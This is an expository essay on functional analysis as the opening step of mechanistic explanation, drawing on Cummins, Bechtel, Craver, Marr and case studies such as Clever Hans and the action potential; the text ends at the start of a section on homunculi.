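# Functional analysis as the first step of a mechanistic explanation

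## What functional analysis is and where it comes in a mechanistic explanation

Functional analysis is a way of explaining how a system manages to do something. The investigator takes a thing the system can do, its capacity, and splits it into simpler operations which together amount to it. Which physical parts perform the operations remains an open question for the time being. Biologists, psychologists and engineers all work this way, and many philosophers of science regard it as the first step of a longer job, mechanistic explanation, which also has to find the parts and show how they work together. (The branch of mathematics called functional analysis, which studies spaces of functions, is a different subject.)

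James Watt's steam engine governor, which Bechtel (1997) goes through part by part in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, illustrates the order of a mechanistic explanation. The first step is to identify what the governor does, which is to keep the engine turning at a roughly constant speed. The second is to identify the operations this requires. Something has to respond to the engine's speed, something has to turn that response into a movement that can work a valve, and something has to let in more or less steam. The third step is to identify the parts that perform these operations. A spindle turns with the flywheel and carries arms that swing outwards as it speeds up, a linkage connects the arms to the steam valve, and the valve controls the flow of steam that drives the flywheel. The last step is to check how the parts are organised. The linkage must close the valve when the arms rise and open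 it when they drop. If it were connected the other way round, every part would still do its own job, but a small gain in speed would let in more steam and the engine would race.

### The terms

Philosophers have proposed many definitions of "mechanism" since the 1990s, and they disagree over, for example, whether a mechanism must work regularly or serve a purpose. The definition now in common use is deliberately minimal and requires neither. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), a phenomenon's mechanism is a set of parts that are responsible for the phenomenon because of how their actions and interactions are organised. This covers mechanisms that work only once and mechanisms that serve no purpose, such as the one behind the greenhouse effect.

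The phenomenon is what the mechanism is meant to explain, stated as something a system does under given conditions. In an example from Bechtel and Abrahamsen's *Explanation* (2005), yeast cells carry out fermentation only when glucose and ADP (a molecule the cell converts into its energy carrier, ATP) are available and oxygen is not. "Yeast ferments sugar" omits these conditions, and so leaves out a good part of what needs explaining. In functional analysis, the phenomenon is usually a capacity to turn certain inputs or conditions into certain outputs.

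An operation is something simpler that is done within the system and contributes to the capacity. Some philosophers call it an "activity", but Bechtel and Abrahamsen prefer "operation" because it draws attention to the parts involved. Typically one part causes a change and another undergoes it, as when a chamber of the heart contracts and moves the blood.

A part is a physical component that carries out one or more operations, so not every piece of a system is a part. Bechtel and Abrahamsen borrow the philosopher Carl Craver's remark that one could dice any system into cubes, but no single cube would do anything that helps to explain the phenomenon. For this reason, they follow Craver in speaking of "working parts".

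Organisation is the spatial, temporal and causal arrangement of parts and operations, and it distinguishes a mechanism from an aggregate. The weight of a heap of sand is the sum of the weights of its grains, however they are arranged, but a heart does not pump if its chambers and valves are arranged differently or its contractions are badly timed.

Finally, localization means assigning operations to parts. Mid-twentieth-century cell biologists divided cellular respiration, the process by which cells extract energy from food, into three major operations and located each one. Glycolysis, the first breakdown of glucose, takes place in the cytoplasm. The citric acid cycle takes place in the inner space of the mitochondrion, a small body within the cell. The third operation, which couples electron transport to ATP production, takes place in the folds of the mitochondrion's inner membrane.

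### Two ways of taking a mechanism apart

Localization requires both a list of operations and a list of parts. Bechtel and Abrahamsen distinguish functional decomposition, which starts from the behaviour of the whole and asks what lower-level operations achieve it, from structural decomposition, which divides the system into component parts. They observe that researchers in different fields generally propose the two decompositions, and that both sides often then keep modifying their lists until they fit together.

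A biochemist who has worked out the series of reactions in glycolysis, including the substances that enter and leave each one, has a functional decomposition. It does not yet include the enzymes, the active parts that start and guide the reactions. Electron microscopists studying the mitochondrion began with structure instead. George Palade described its folded inner membrane in 1952, and Humberto Fernández-Morán and colleagues later found small knobs on the folds. These findings came several years before anyone recognised what the structures did.

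When the two lists do fit, each supports the other. For decades biologists suspected that the Golgi apparatus, a structure visible in stained cells, was an artefact of the staining. Palade and Albert Claude made a good argument for this in 1949, when they produced similar-looking structures from materials much like the stains. Palade later showed that newly made proteins travel to the Golgi region, where the cell concentrates them into packets for secretion. After this evidence about an operation, serious investigators no longer doubted that the part existed. Likewise, a persistent failure to find any part that performs an operation is some reason to think that the system does not perform it.

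But the lists may not match one to one. In *Parts as proxies*, the biologist Daniel McShea raises this problem for researchers who estimate how many functions an organism has by counting its parts, because functional units do not always coincide with discrete structures. Several structures may jointly perform one operation, and one structure may contribute to several operations. A part's contribution may also change with circumstances. In *Getting over Atomism*, Daniel Burnston therefore argues that mechanists should commit only to decompositions that hold within a context, and should try to understand the organisation that produces different divisions of labour in different contexts.

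The lists can also fail to match because the functional one is wrong about this system, even though it would be right about another. The philosopher Timothy van Gelder compared Watt's governor with an imaginary computational governor, which would measure the speed of the flywheel, compare it with the desired speed, calculate a correction and adjust the valve. An engineer who had never seen Watt's device might list those operations as what any governor must do. But nothing in Watt's device compares or calculates as a separate step. The arms rise to an angle that depends on the speed, and the angle moves the valve. Van Gelder took the contrast to count against dividing such a system into components with distinct jobs. Bechtel disagrees, with reason, since one explains Watt's governor by saying what the arms, the linkage and the valve each do. But he concedes that a task analysis drawn up in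 advance may not correspond to what the parts are doing, and he thinks the warning applies to the brain as well.

It applies with some force to cognitive science because cognitive scientists often stop at the operations. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that their mechanisms often consist of a set of computational tasks that lead from a stimulus to behaviour, without specifying how the brain performs them. Philosophers call an account with such gaps a mechanism sketch. Leaving the parts open is legitimate, and it makes functional analysis possible before anyone has looked inside. But it also means that one kind of evidence, the kind that vindicated the Golgi apparatus, is not yet available.

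### Where the idea came from

Later writers took their picture of a complex system from Herbert Simon. His *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) describes hierarchies of components whose parts interact more strongly with each other than with the parts of other components. If many systems are like this, splitting a system up is a sensible way to begin studying it. How such a system divides into components will generally depend on which phenomenon is chosen, so that choice affects where to begin.

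The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman with first stating this last point explicitly, that every mechanism is a mechanism of some phenomenon. In *Articulation of Parts Explanation in Biology and the Rational Search for them* (1971), Kauffman set out to show, from the way biologists explain by articulating parts, that forming a hypothesis involves more reasoning than was fashionable to believe. The fashionable opinion was that hypotheses come in flashes, like the chemist Kekulé's vision of a snake biting its tail, and so there can be no logic of search. Kauffman's two claims fit together because a biologist who has said what the organism is doing already has something to reason from.

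The philosopher Robert Cummins supplied the account of the operations in *Functional Analysis* (1975), which proposed that to ascribe a function to a thing is to single out one of its capacities for the part it plays in explaining a capacity of the larger system. The heart functions as a pump relative to an analysis of how the circulatory system transports food, oxygen and wastes. It also makes a noise, but the noise is not part of the explanation of circulation. On this view, we have to choose a capacity of the whole to explain before we can say what a part's function is. The choice need not depend on evolutionary theory. Cummins argued that if flying stopped helping pigeons survive as a species, we would still say that their wings enable them to fly, and their flight would still need an anatomical explanation.

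Cummins described what functional explanations are but said little about how a research programme gets from one to a finished mechanism. Bechtel and Richardson addressed that question in *Discovering Complexity*. They treated decomposition and localization as useful but fallible heuristics, and used cases from cell biology, neuroscience and genetics to identify the points at which scientists have to choose. Their decision tree begins with a provisional characterisation of the phenomenon and includes branches for cases in which it turns out that the system can't be split up or that an operation has no definite location.

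Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, then defined mechanisms as entities and activities that regularly produce changes "from start or set-up to finish or termination conditions". To describe a mechanism in this way, one has to know where it starts and finishes before asking what happens in between. Machamer and his colleagues were suspicious of talk about capacities, and pointed out that nobody knows aspirin has the capacity to relieve a headache without knowing that it produces headache relief. They were criticising philosophers who appeal only to entities and their dispositions and leave out activities. Their point is also a fairly good argument for beginning with the phenomenon, since we need evidence that a system does something before we can usefully analyse its capacity to do it.

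### Why the order matters

Philosophers sometimes call Kauffman's principle "Glennan's Law", after Stuart Glennan, who maintained in *Mechanisms and the Nature of Causation* (1996) that one cannot identify a mechanism without saying what it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a truism, but a consequential one, because what is inside a mechanism depends on relevance to the phenomenon rather than on physical boundaries such as an animal's skin or a machine's casing. The kidney belongs both to the mechanism that regulates the body's water and salts and to the one that regulates blood pressure, and different facts about it matter in each. An intake valve is a component of the mechanism that runs an engine and, if we want to explain the engine's noise, also a component of a mechanism for making noise.

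A mistake in describing the phenomenon therefore carries over into the later steps. Suppose an investigator writes that the governor slows the engine when it runs too fast, but omits that it also speeds the engine up when it runs too slowly. The investigator will then list cutting off steam as an operation, but not letting more in, and will look for a part that works like a brake. The obvious way to check the organisation will be to overspeed the engine and see whether it slows down. It does, so the account passes. The later steps may not expose the error, because each is judged against the description given in the first.

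Which phenomenon to explain depends on what people are interested in, but the phenomenon has to exist, and people can be wrong about what a system does. Once an investigator has chosen a phenomenon, there are facts about which parts and operations contribute to it.

Researchers often find this out late, when they study the parts. Bechtel and Richardson call the resulting revision "reconstituting the phenomenon", and *Discovering Complexity* (1993) has a chapter on it. Less drastic revisions, to the list of operations, are also common. In 1861 the physician Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to an area in the frontal cortex, and many researchers took him to have located language in general. In 1874 Carl Wernicke instead distinguished several language-related operations and assigned them to different areas. Bechtel considers such simple first attempts a good way to start, since new evidence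 can often reveal their shortcomings and indicate how to revise them.

Stating the phenomenon is called the first step because the other steps depend on it, even though it may not come first in the laboratory and may be revised in light of the parts. A neuroscientist may well begin by examining a lesion under a microscope. But she can call the damaged tissue part of a mechanism only if she already has some phenomenon in mind, and if the description of that phenomenon changes, she has to ask again whether the tissue belongs.

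## Stating the phenomenon to be explained

Investigators infer a phenomenon, something a system does regularly, from particular records. In *Saving the Phenomena* (1988), James Bogen and James Woodward called the records data and the stable patterns behind them phenomena. One of their examples is the melting point of lead. A chemist who melts several samples gets a scatter of thermometer readings, because instruments drift, samples contain impurities and people misjudge the moment of melting. From these readings she infers that lead melts at about 327 °C, a figure that may not match any of them. Chemists try to explain why lead melts at that temperature, not why a thermometer showed 326.4 °C one afternoon, since that reading came from a combination of causes that will probably never recur.

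Colaço (2018) points out in *Rip It Up and Start Again* that researchers rely on data because they take the phenomenon to have caused them. If something else could have caused the same data, they are no longer good evidence for that phenomenon, even when nobody disputes the data themselves. Researchers guard against this by reproducing the pattern, in the same setting and in different ones, and by noting where it appears and where it doesn't. They end up with a description of some features that occur together and the conditions under which they occur.

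Researchers use the description of a phenomenon to decide where the search for its mechanism should begin and end. Darden (2008), in *Mechanisms and Models*, gives the example of DNA replication, which starts with one double helix and ends with two. A biologist who has described replication this way knows that an account is incomplete if it stops when the helix has unwound.

### What a full statement contains

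In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver offers a checklist for characterising a phenomenon and fills it in for the action potential, the brief electrical pulse that travels along a nerve fibre. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described this pulse in 1952 from experiments on the squid giant axon, a fibre thick enough to hold an electrode. The voltages below are differences between the inside and outside of the cell membrane, in thousandths of a volt (mV).

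| What to specify | For the action potential |
|---|---|
| Features of the event | The voltage rests at −60 to −70 mV, rises rapidly to about +35 mV, falls below its resting value and recovers. For a while afterwards the cell is harder to excite (the refractory period). |
| Precipitating conditions, which start it | A large enough shift of the voltage towards zero in the cell body or at the base of the axon |
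| Inhibiting conditions, which block it | Tetrodotoxin, the pufferfish poison, which stops sodium from flowing through its channels; removal of sodium from the fluid outside the cell |
| Modulating conditions, which alter it | The diameter of the neuron, the density of channels in the membrane, the concentration of sodium outside |
| Behaviour in non-standard conditions | The currents that flow when an experimenter's circuit holds the voltage fixed, which never happens in a living squid |
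| By-products | The "gating charge", a very slight movement of charge across the membrane as sodium channels activate |

The phenomenon should be stated in detail because two proposed mechanisms may account equally well for what a system ordinarily does but differ in how well they account for its other features. Measured values can also rule out a mechanism. In 1902 the physiologist Julius Bernstein proposed that during a nerve impulse the membrane briefly lets all kinds of ions through, so that the voltage across it collapses. If the phenomenon is "the resting voltage disappears for a moment", Bernstein's proposal explains it. But a collapse would bring the voltage to about zero, and when Hodgkin and Huxley put an electrode inside the axon in 1939, they found that the voltage rose well above zero. Bernstein's mechanism can't explain the phenomenon once its description includes this positive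 peak.

Craver includes the gating charge as a by-product because any correct account of the sodium channel has to yield it, even though it apparently contributes nothing to the cell's signalling. On the textbook account, part of the channel protein is a coil with regularly spaced positive charges. The coil rotates when the channel activates, and the gating charge equals the amount of charge that this rotation would carry across the membrane. A rival account in which the channel opened equally well but moved no charge would fail to explain the gating charge, though it might explain everything else.

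Craver asks for an accurate and complete characterisation of the phenomenon, but completeness is a lot to ask of a first step. Hodgkin and Huxley listed eight features of the action potential, and neuroscientists have since added others. By Craver's standard, a model that fitted only the original eight would not explain the action potential. Researchers did not measure the gating charge until 1973, when they were already looking for the moving parts of channels. If they had waited for a complete characterisation, they would never have begun that search. The checklist seems more useful as a set of questions to keep open. An empty row marks a place where rival accounts could disagree without anyone noticing.

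### Contrastive questions

People rarely ask about a whole phenomenon at once; they usually ask why one thing happened rather than another. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* follows Bas van Fraassen in treating what needs explaining as a fact contrasted with alternatives that did not occur, which it calls "foils". The stock example is the bank robber Willie Sutton, also used in *Concreteness and Abstraction in Everyday Explanation* by Bechlivanidis, Lagnado and colleagues. When a reporter asked why he robbed banks, Sutton is supposed to have replied that that was where the money was. This is a good answer to why he robbed banks rather than grocers, but the reporter presumably wanted to know why he robbed banks instead of getting a job.

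The choice of foil changes which facts are relevant. The neuron fired rather than staying at rest because the stimulus passed the threshold. But if the question is why the voltage peaked near +35 mV rather than at +20 mV, the strength of the stimulus hardly matters, and the answer depends mainly on how sodium is distributed across the membrane. The pulse ended so soon because the sodium channels inactivated and potassium flowed out, neither of which helps to explain why the pulse started.

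In *Are More Details Better?* (2020), Craver and David Kaplan answer a common complaint against mechanists, that they must regard every added detail as an improvement. They argue that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that relevance depends on the contrast being explained. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they propose that a complete account would include all the relevant parts, properties, activities and organisational features, and only those. So a complete explanation of a narrow contrast may be short, while someone who asks how the action potential works, with no particular contrast in mind, needs an account that covers every row of the table.

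This answers the complaint, but if each contrast has its own set of relevant factors, and a mechanism consists of the relevant factors, then a squid axon contains one mechanism for the height of the pulse, another for its duration, and so on without end. It is more natural to say that one mechanism is responsible for the whole phenomenon and that the contrast determines which facts about the mechanism belong in the answer. Contrasts also complicate the usual test for relevance, which is to interfere with a part and see whether the phenomenon changes. A poison that kills the cell changes the peak voltage, but it does not explain why the peak is +35 mV rather than +20 mV. To explain that, one needs an intervention that moves the peak from +35 to +20 mV, such as diluting the sodium outside the cell.

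### How a statement can fail

An incomplete statement can still be about the right phenomenon, but being wrong about what the phenomenon is, or whether there is one, is a worse error. Colaço (2020), in *Recharacterizing scientific phenomena*, takes two of these errors, lumping and splitting, from Craver and Lindley Darden. Lumping means treating two phenomena as one. The standard example is how researchers understood memory before they studied the patient H.M., whose surgeon had removed his hippocampus. H.M. could not form new memories of events, but he could learn new tasks, even though he didn't explicitly remember learning them. Many researchers concluded that "memory" had covered at least two capacities.

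Splitting, the reverse of lumping, means treating one phenomenon as several. Physicians long had separate names for consumption of the lungs, scrofula in the neck and Pott's disease of the spine. They could show that all three were forms of tuberculosis only after Robert Koch identified the tubercle bacillus in 1882.

A phenomenon may also be fictional, because the system never does what is described. Or it may be an artefact, where something repeatable happens but the investigators' own procedure causes it. These two errors can easily occur together, as they did with Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin.

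Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolmaster, had spent years teaching his horse Hans arithmetic. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof and was usually right. In 1904 a commission that included the psychologist Carl Stumpf examined him and found no trickery. Other people could question Hans while von Osten was away and still get correct answers, which seemed to exclude any private signal between horse and owner. The data were therefore good, and the obvious statement of the phenomenon was that Hans, when asked an arithmetical question, works out the answer and taps it.

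Stumpf's student Oskar Pfungst then varied conditions that nobody had varied systematically. In one test, one person whispered a number to Hans and a second person whispered another, so nobody present knew the sum. Hans nearly always failed. He also failed when blinkers kept him from seeing the questioner. Pfungst then watched the questioners. After asking, they bent forward very slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, they relaxed and their heads came up a little, and Hans stopped. They did not know they were doing this. Pfungst could start and stop the tapping by making the same movements, without asking Hans anything.

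In the terms of Craver's checklist, the accepted statement omitted a precipitating condition, a visible questioner who knows the answer. It also omitted the corresponding inhibiting conditions, which are easy to test once someone thinks of them. Repeating a result shows that some phenomenon is stable, but not what the phenomenon is. Replication did not help here because every new questioner was also visible and knew the answer.

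An investigator who believed that the horse Hans could do arithmetic would have analysed this capacity into operations such as understanding the question, calculating and counting off the taps. Hans performed none of these. The questioner did the calculating, so the horse and the person produced the right answers together. The capacity that needed explaining was Hans's ability to start and stop tapping in response to head movements too small for the people making them to notice. Psychologists face a milder form of this problem whenever they ask whether a task measures the capacity they intend it to measure.

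### Rejecting a statement

Pfungst could replace the old statement with a better one because he had found a single cause behind all of Hans's successes. Researchers do not always find such a cause. Colaço's case study in *Rip It Up and Start Again* is memory transfer, a supposed phenomenon that several laboratories studied in the 1960s and 1970s.

The psychologist James McConnell trained flatworms to react to a light by pairing it with an electric shock. He then fed them to hungry, untrained worms and reported that these cannibals did better on their first day of training than cannibals that had eaten untrained worms.

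In 1962 he concluded that learning seemed to pass from one animal to another through cannibalism. Other groups then injected untrained rodents with extracts from the brains of trained ones.

Later experiments weakened the evidence. Critics found that worms may become more reactive to light without associating it with anything, a change called sensitisation. In 1966 two of these critics got results like McConnell's from donor worms that they had shocked but not trained. In the same year, researchers from several laboratories reported eighteen experiments that failed to reproduce one of the main results with rats. In another group's experiment, rats that received extract from light-trained donors did better when they were rewarded for choosing the dark, the opposite of the predicted effect. Georges Ungar used 4,000 rats and mice and isolated a peptide that he believed carried the memory, but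 neither he nor anyone else could produce the effect consistently. Louis Irwin, a supporter of the programme, blamed its loss of credibility on "simply the unreliability of the phenomenon".

The sociologists Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch have argued that nobody ever disproved memory transfer. Each criticism applied to only some of the experiments, and on their account scientists mostly lost interest. Colaço accepts that no single criticism covered every experiment, but he denies that the critics needed one that did. They used what he calls a defeater strategy, taking the experiments one at a time and showing that each result fails to support the conclusion. If I learn that a red lamp is shining on a vase, the vase may still be red, but its looking red is no longer a reason to think so. Once critics have done this to every piece of evidence, no reason remains to accept the conclusion.

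This seems right, but it only justifies dropping the statement and leaves open whether something similar occurs. *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms* (Francken, Slors and Craver 2022) mentions a 2018 experiment in which David Glanzman's laboratory transferred sensitisation between sea slugs using RNA. This is memory transfer if memory is defined broadly, as any stimulus-specific internal change through which past experience alters later responses. It isn't memory transfer as McConnell characterised it, because he meant associative learning, and his critics said he had mistaken sensitisation for that.

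### Revising a statement in light of the parts

Reconstituting a phenomenon, in Bechtel and Richardson's sense, is less drastic than rejecting it. They hold that "there is feedback between phenomena and explanatory models". Craver states a similar idea as a rule that a supposed phenomenon should be split if two distinct mechanisms turn out to underlie it.

Colaço thinks this is too hasty. His example is long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in how strongly some nerve cells excite others after intense stimulation. Terje Lømo described it in 1966 in the hippocampus of anaesthetised rabbits. Tim Bliss and Tony Gardner-Medwin later produced it in rabbits without anaesthetic, and so widened the stated conditions under which it occurs. None of them was trying to explain it at the time, so researchers can evidently revise a statement of a phenomenon without knowing anything about its mechanism.

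In the 1980s researchers found that potentiation in the part of the hippocampus Lømo had studied depends on the NMDA receptor, a protein that responds to the transmitter glutamate, and that some potentiation elsewhere does not. By Craver's rule they should have split the phenomenon at that point. Instead they compared what triggers the effect in different places and how strong it is. In 2004 Robert Malenka and Mark Bear wrote that long-term potentiation is not a single phenomenon, and they urged colleagues to specify which synapse and trigger they were studying. Later work showed that stimulation that produces the NMDA-dependent form inhibits some of the others.

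Colaço concludes that a difference in mechanism is a reason to suspend judgement about a statement of the phenomenon and test it again. The difference is not yet a reason to reject the statement, because different mechanisms can start under the same conditions and produce the same result. Researchers should reject the statement when they find the phenomenon's features without the stated conditions, or the reverse.

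The distinction is sound, but the two positions are closer than they look. Craver counts tetrodotoxin among the inhibiting conditions of the action potential. By the same standard, a drug that blocks NMDA receptors is an inhibiting condition of one form of potentiation and not of the other, which is a difference in the phenomenon itself. Finding a difference in the parts will often immediately suggest an experiment of this kind, but Colaço's point is that somebody still has to run it.

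### Writing the capacity as a function

Many of these errors persist because the phenomenon is stated loosely. "Hans can calculate", for example, does not specify what he responds to. One remedy is to write the capacity as a function, with defined sets of inputs and outputs and a rule that assigns an output to each input.

The neuroscientist David Marr made stating the phenomenon the first of three levels of analysis in *Vision* (1982). This computational level covers what a system computes and why, while the other two cover the procedure it follows and the hardware that runs the procedure. Marr's example was a cash register, which performs addition. Addition is suitable because it meets shoppers' expectations of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should make no difference, paying for them in two piles should come to the same total, and returning an item should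 cancel its price. Multiplication would not work, since a single free item would make the whole basket free. Knowing why the machine computes something thus gives an investigator grounds for checking what it computes before opening it.

Iris van Rooij and Giosuè Baggio, in *Theory Before the Test* (2021), argue that psychologists should aim to explain capacities, and that they can assess whether a proposed function is plausible before collecting new data. For example, they can check whether any real system could compute the function with the time and memory available.

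Take a bird that collects food from several sites and returns to its nest. "The bird plans an efficient route" sounds harmless. Written as a function, it might become:

- Input: a nest, *n* feeding sites and the distance between every two places.
- Output: the shortest round trip that starts at the nest and visits every site once.

With five sites there are 60 possible round trips, if direction doesn't matter. With twenty there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁸, and a computer that checked a billion every second would need nearly forty years. Cleverer methods exist, but no known method guarantees the shortest trip in every case without the amount of computation growing explosively as sites are added. So it is not credible that birds compute this function for every number of sites.

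The investigator has to change the proposed function. She might restrict the input to a handful of sites, which makes the original output feasible to compute. Or she might change the output, so that the bird always flies to the nearest site it has not yet visited, which for twenty sites requires checking only 210 distances. These revisions describe different capacities, which the phrase "efficient route" did not distinguish. An experimenter can tell them apart by arranging a few sites so that flying to the nearest one first makes the whole route longer. Checking feasibility can only rule functions out, however, because many functions are easy to compute and the bird may compute none of them.

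A mathematical function can fit the data without describing what happens inside the system. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations describe very accurately how the current across the membrane depends on voltage and time. But as Craver stresses, Hodgkin and Huxley warned that equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the axon's behaviour just as well. They used two variables for the sodium current, although one would have been enough, because two made the curves easier to fit.

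The objection to formalising early is that it can make a mistake harder to correct. Investigators have to choose the inputs and outputs when they know least, and once there are proofs and simulations of a function, people may study the function and forget the system. For example, some theorists built models of memory transfer while its existence was still in doubt. When one experimenter conceded that talk of its mechanism was close to science fiction, a modeller replied that it was no more so than Einstein's derivation of E = mc² before there was any experimental evidence for it. The mathematics could not have shown that the effect was unreliable. Similarly, someone could have written Hans's supposed ability to add as a clear, easily computed function from pairs of numbers to their sum, even though the horse could not add.

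Defenders can reply that verbal descriptions also entrench mistakes, and make them harder to find. Writing down a function requires listing its inputs, so researchers can then test whether the output changes when the listed inputs stay the same and everything else varies. For Hans, the only listed input would have been the question. Pfungst in effect kept the question the same but changed what the questioner knew and whether Hans could see the questioner, and the answers went wrong. Van Rooij and Baggio also expect theorists to revise a function repeatedly, so they need not keep the first version.

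The reply is convincing when a statement of the phenomenon gets its conditions wrong, as long as someone varies what the function leaves out. It is less convincing when the phenomenon may not exist. In that case, it makes sense to produce the effect reliably before writing the function.

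## Splitting a capacity into operations

Once investigators have described a capacity as a function from inputs to outputs, they can ask how the system gets from one to the other. Sometimes a general law is enough to answer this. Otherwise they have to split the capacity into operations. Cummins called the first approach the subsumption strategy and the second the analytical strategy, and he argued that talk of functions belongs with the second.

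### Subsumption and analysis

Both strategies explain dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a particular way under certain conditions, such as sugar's tendency to dissolve in water. Many things do not dissolve in water, so something about sugar must account for the difference. Cummins treats a capacity as much the same thing as a disposition, but "capacity" is the more natural word when we mean to analyse it.

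His example of subsumption comes from the philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy, who used the word "elevancy" for an object's tendency to rise in water of its own accord. Suppose someone holds a one-litre block of wood with a mass of 0.6 kg under water and then lets go. By Archimedes' principle, the water pushes the block up with a force equal to the weight of the water it displaces, which is 9.8 newtons for one litre. The block itself weighs only about 5.9 newtons. The hand had been cancelling the difference, so on release there is a net upward force of about 3.9 newtons and the block rises. In general, for an object of mass *m* and volume *V* in water of density *ρ*, with *g* the acceleration due to gravity, the net upward force is

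*f* = (*ρV* − *m*)*g*

and the object is elevant if *f* is greater than zero. This explanation cites one feature of the block, its low density, together with laws that apply equally to stones. It mentions no operations, because nothing in the block performs a step towards rising.

The analytical strategy goes as follows:

1. Choose a capacity of the system.
2. Find other capacities, belonging either to the system or to its components.
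3. Specify how they are organised. Cummins calls the organisation a "program", by which he means only that someone could write it down as a program or flow chart.
4. Show that exercising these capacities in this organisation produces, or amounts to, an exercise of the original capacity.
5. Do the same for each of the new capacities, until those that remain can be explained by subsumption.

A physiologist divides an organism into circulatory, digestive and nervous systems, then divides the capacities of each system among its organs, and continues until ordinary physics and chemistry can explain the remaining capacities. An electrical engineer's circuit diagram is also this kind of analysis. Each symbol stands for any physical object with a certain capacity, and the lines between the symbols show the program.

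Analysis can explain how an animal acquires a capacity as well as how it exercises one. The behaviourist John Watson tried to explain maze running as a chain of conditioned responses, each triggered by the previous response or by something the animal met as a result of it. If he had been right, learning a maze would have consisted of many separate cases of simple conditioning. Cummins thought that Watson's analysis had limited value but that psychologists still used its strategy.

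In *Analysis and Subsumption in the Behaviorism of Hull* (1983), Cummins took the stricter view that subsumption under causal laws suits changes of state but is the wrong way to explain capacities, which are most of what psychologists have to explain. However, elevancy is a disposition, and Archimedes' principle explains it well. Cummins's earlier view seems safer, since it makes the choice of strategy depend on how much of the explanation rests on the organisation.

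### What it means to have a function

Cummins defines a function in terms of an analysis. Let *s* be a system, *x* something in it, and *A* an analysis of how *s* is able to *ψ*. Relative to *A*, the function of *x* in *s* is to *φ* if and only if

- *x* is capable of *φ*-ing in *s*, and
- *A* explains adequately how *s* can *ψ*, and does so partly by citing the capacity of *x* to *φ*.

The function of *x* is the capacity of *x* that the analysis has to cite. Cummins illustrates this with an assembly line. The line can make its product because each worker or machine can do a certain task, and doing the tasks in the right order results in the product. A worker can do many other things, such as whistle, but his function is the task that helps to explain how the line makes the product. If the line makes two products, a skill may be his function with respect to one and irrelevant to the other.

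The assembly line has a part for every operation, but Cummins also describes a case without such parts. Someone who knows nothing about cookery can bake a cake by following a recipe whose instructions require no special skill. The recipe explains this capacity by splitting it into operations such as measuring, stirring and heating. But the whole cook does the stirring, rather than any one part of him. Cummins therefore gives a second version of the definition, which assigns functions to activities of the whole system. Relative to one recipe, stirring the mixture might have the function of keeping it from sticking to the pot, and it might have a different function in another recipe or later in the same one.

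This is an extreme case of operations not matching parts one to one, because an investigator can assign the stirring only to the cook as a whole.

### A vending machine

Consider a machine that sells one kind of drink at £1.30 a can and accepts coins of 10p, 20p, 50p and £1. Its capacity, written as a function, is:

- Input: a sequence of coins.
- Output: nothing while the coins total less than £1.30. As soon as they total £1.30 or more, one can and coins worth the difference.

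Here is one analysis of it, with all amounts in pence:

1. Set the running total to 0.
2. Wait for a coin, and identify its value when it arrives.
3. Add this value to the total.
4. Compare the total with 130. If it is less than 130, return to step 2. Otherwise go on to step 5.
5. Release a can.
6. Subtract 130 from the total. The result is the change owed.
7. If the change owed is 0, return to step 1. Otherwise pay out the largest coin that is no greater than the amount owed, subtract its value from that amount, and repeat step 7.

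Suppose a customer inserts £1, then 20p, then 50p.

| Event | Running total | Change owed | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 goes in | 100 | – | 100 is less than 130, so the machine waits |
| 20p goes in | 120 | – | 120 is less than 130, so the machine waits |
| 50p goes in | 170 | 40 | 170 is more than 130, so the machine releases a can |
| 20p comes out | – | 20 | The machine still owes money and repeats step 7 |
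| 20p comes out | – | 0 | The machine resets the total |

The analysis also shows that the machine never needs to give a £1 coin in change, which is easy to miss if one looks only at the function. The total before the last coin is at most 120p, and the last coin is worth at most 100p, so the machine never owes more than 90p.

Suppose an engineer now opens the machine for the first time and finds a wire coil whose current changes differently as each kind of coin passes. Relative to the analysis, the coil's function is to identify coins, because it can do this and because step 2 helps explain how the machine makes a sale. The coil may also warm the casing slightly, but that isn't its function relative to this analysis. To explain how the coil distinguishes a 20p from a 50p, the engineer would subsume its behaviour under the laws of electromagnetism instead of analysing it further.

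A stallholder with a cash tin could follow the same seven steps. One person would then perform all the operations, as the cook does. The machine might also get the same results by other steps, such as counting down from 130.

### When an analysis is worth having

A true analysis may explain little. Cummins proposed three measures of how interesting an analysis is: how much simpler the operations are than the capacity, how much they differ from it in kind, and how complex the organisation connecting them is. The measures are related, because it takes more organisation to produce a sophisticated capacity from simple and very different operations.

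The analysis of the vending machine does reasonably well by these measures. Adding and comparing two numbers are much simpler than conducting a sale, and different in kind from it. Paying out a coin does less well because it resembles giving change, so step 7 may need further analysis. The organisation has a branch and two loops, and the order of the steps matters. If step 5 came before step 4, the machine would hand over a can for the first 10p. An analysis into "take the right payment" and "give the right change" would also be true of the machine, but it would explain very little because each operation is about as hard to understand as the whole.

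Cummins gives the noise of the circulatory system as an example of a poor analysis. Each part of the system continually makes its own sound, and together these sounds make up a characteristic noise. The heart contributes the throb, and because it can beat at different rates, the noise can have different tempos. This is presumably true, but it analyses a capacity to make a noise into operations that make only slightly simpler noises, and combining them takes hardly any organisation. One might as well explain the noise by the laws of acoustics. Saying that the heart's function is to throb audibly is therefore "comparatively strained and pointless", though Cummins does not claim that it is false. He would not object to it if a psychologist explained some human disposition by citing the regular thump of the heart.

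No sharp line separates the vending machine from the circulatory noise, and Cummins concedes that philosophers may find this disappointing. The measures do explain why analysis has seemed so promising in psychology. When the organisation explains nearly everything, the physical details explain very little, so a person and a computer might solve a problem in much the same way. By contrast, a bell and a synthesiser may make similar sounds, but nobody would expect the explanations of those sounds to be alike.

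### Inner agents

An analysis can go wrong by including an operation that requires the capacity being explained. Suppose someone says that we see because the eye sends a picture to the brain and something in the brain looks at it. Looking at a picture is seeing, so we still have to explain how the inner viewer sees. If we explain that by putting another viewer inside the first, we start an infinite regress. Philosophers call such an inner agent a homunculus, Latin for "little man".

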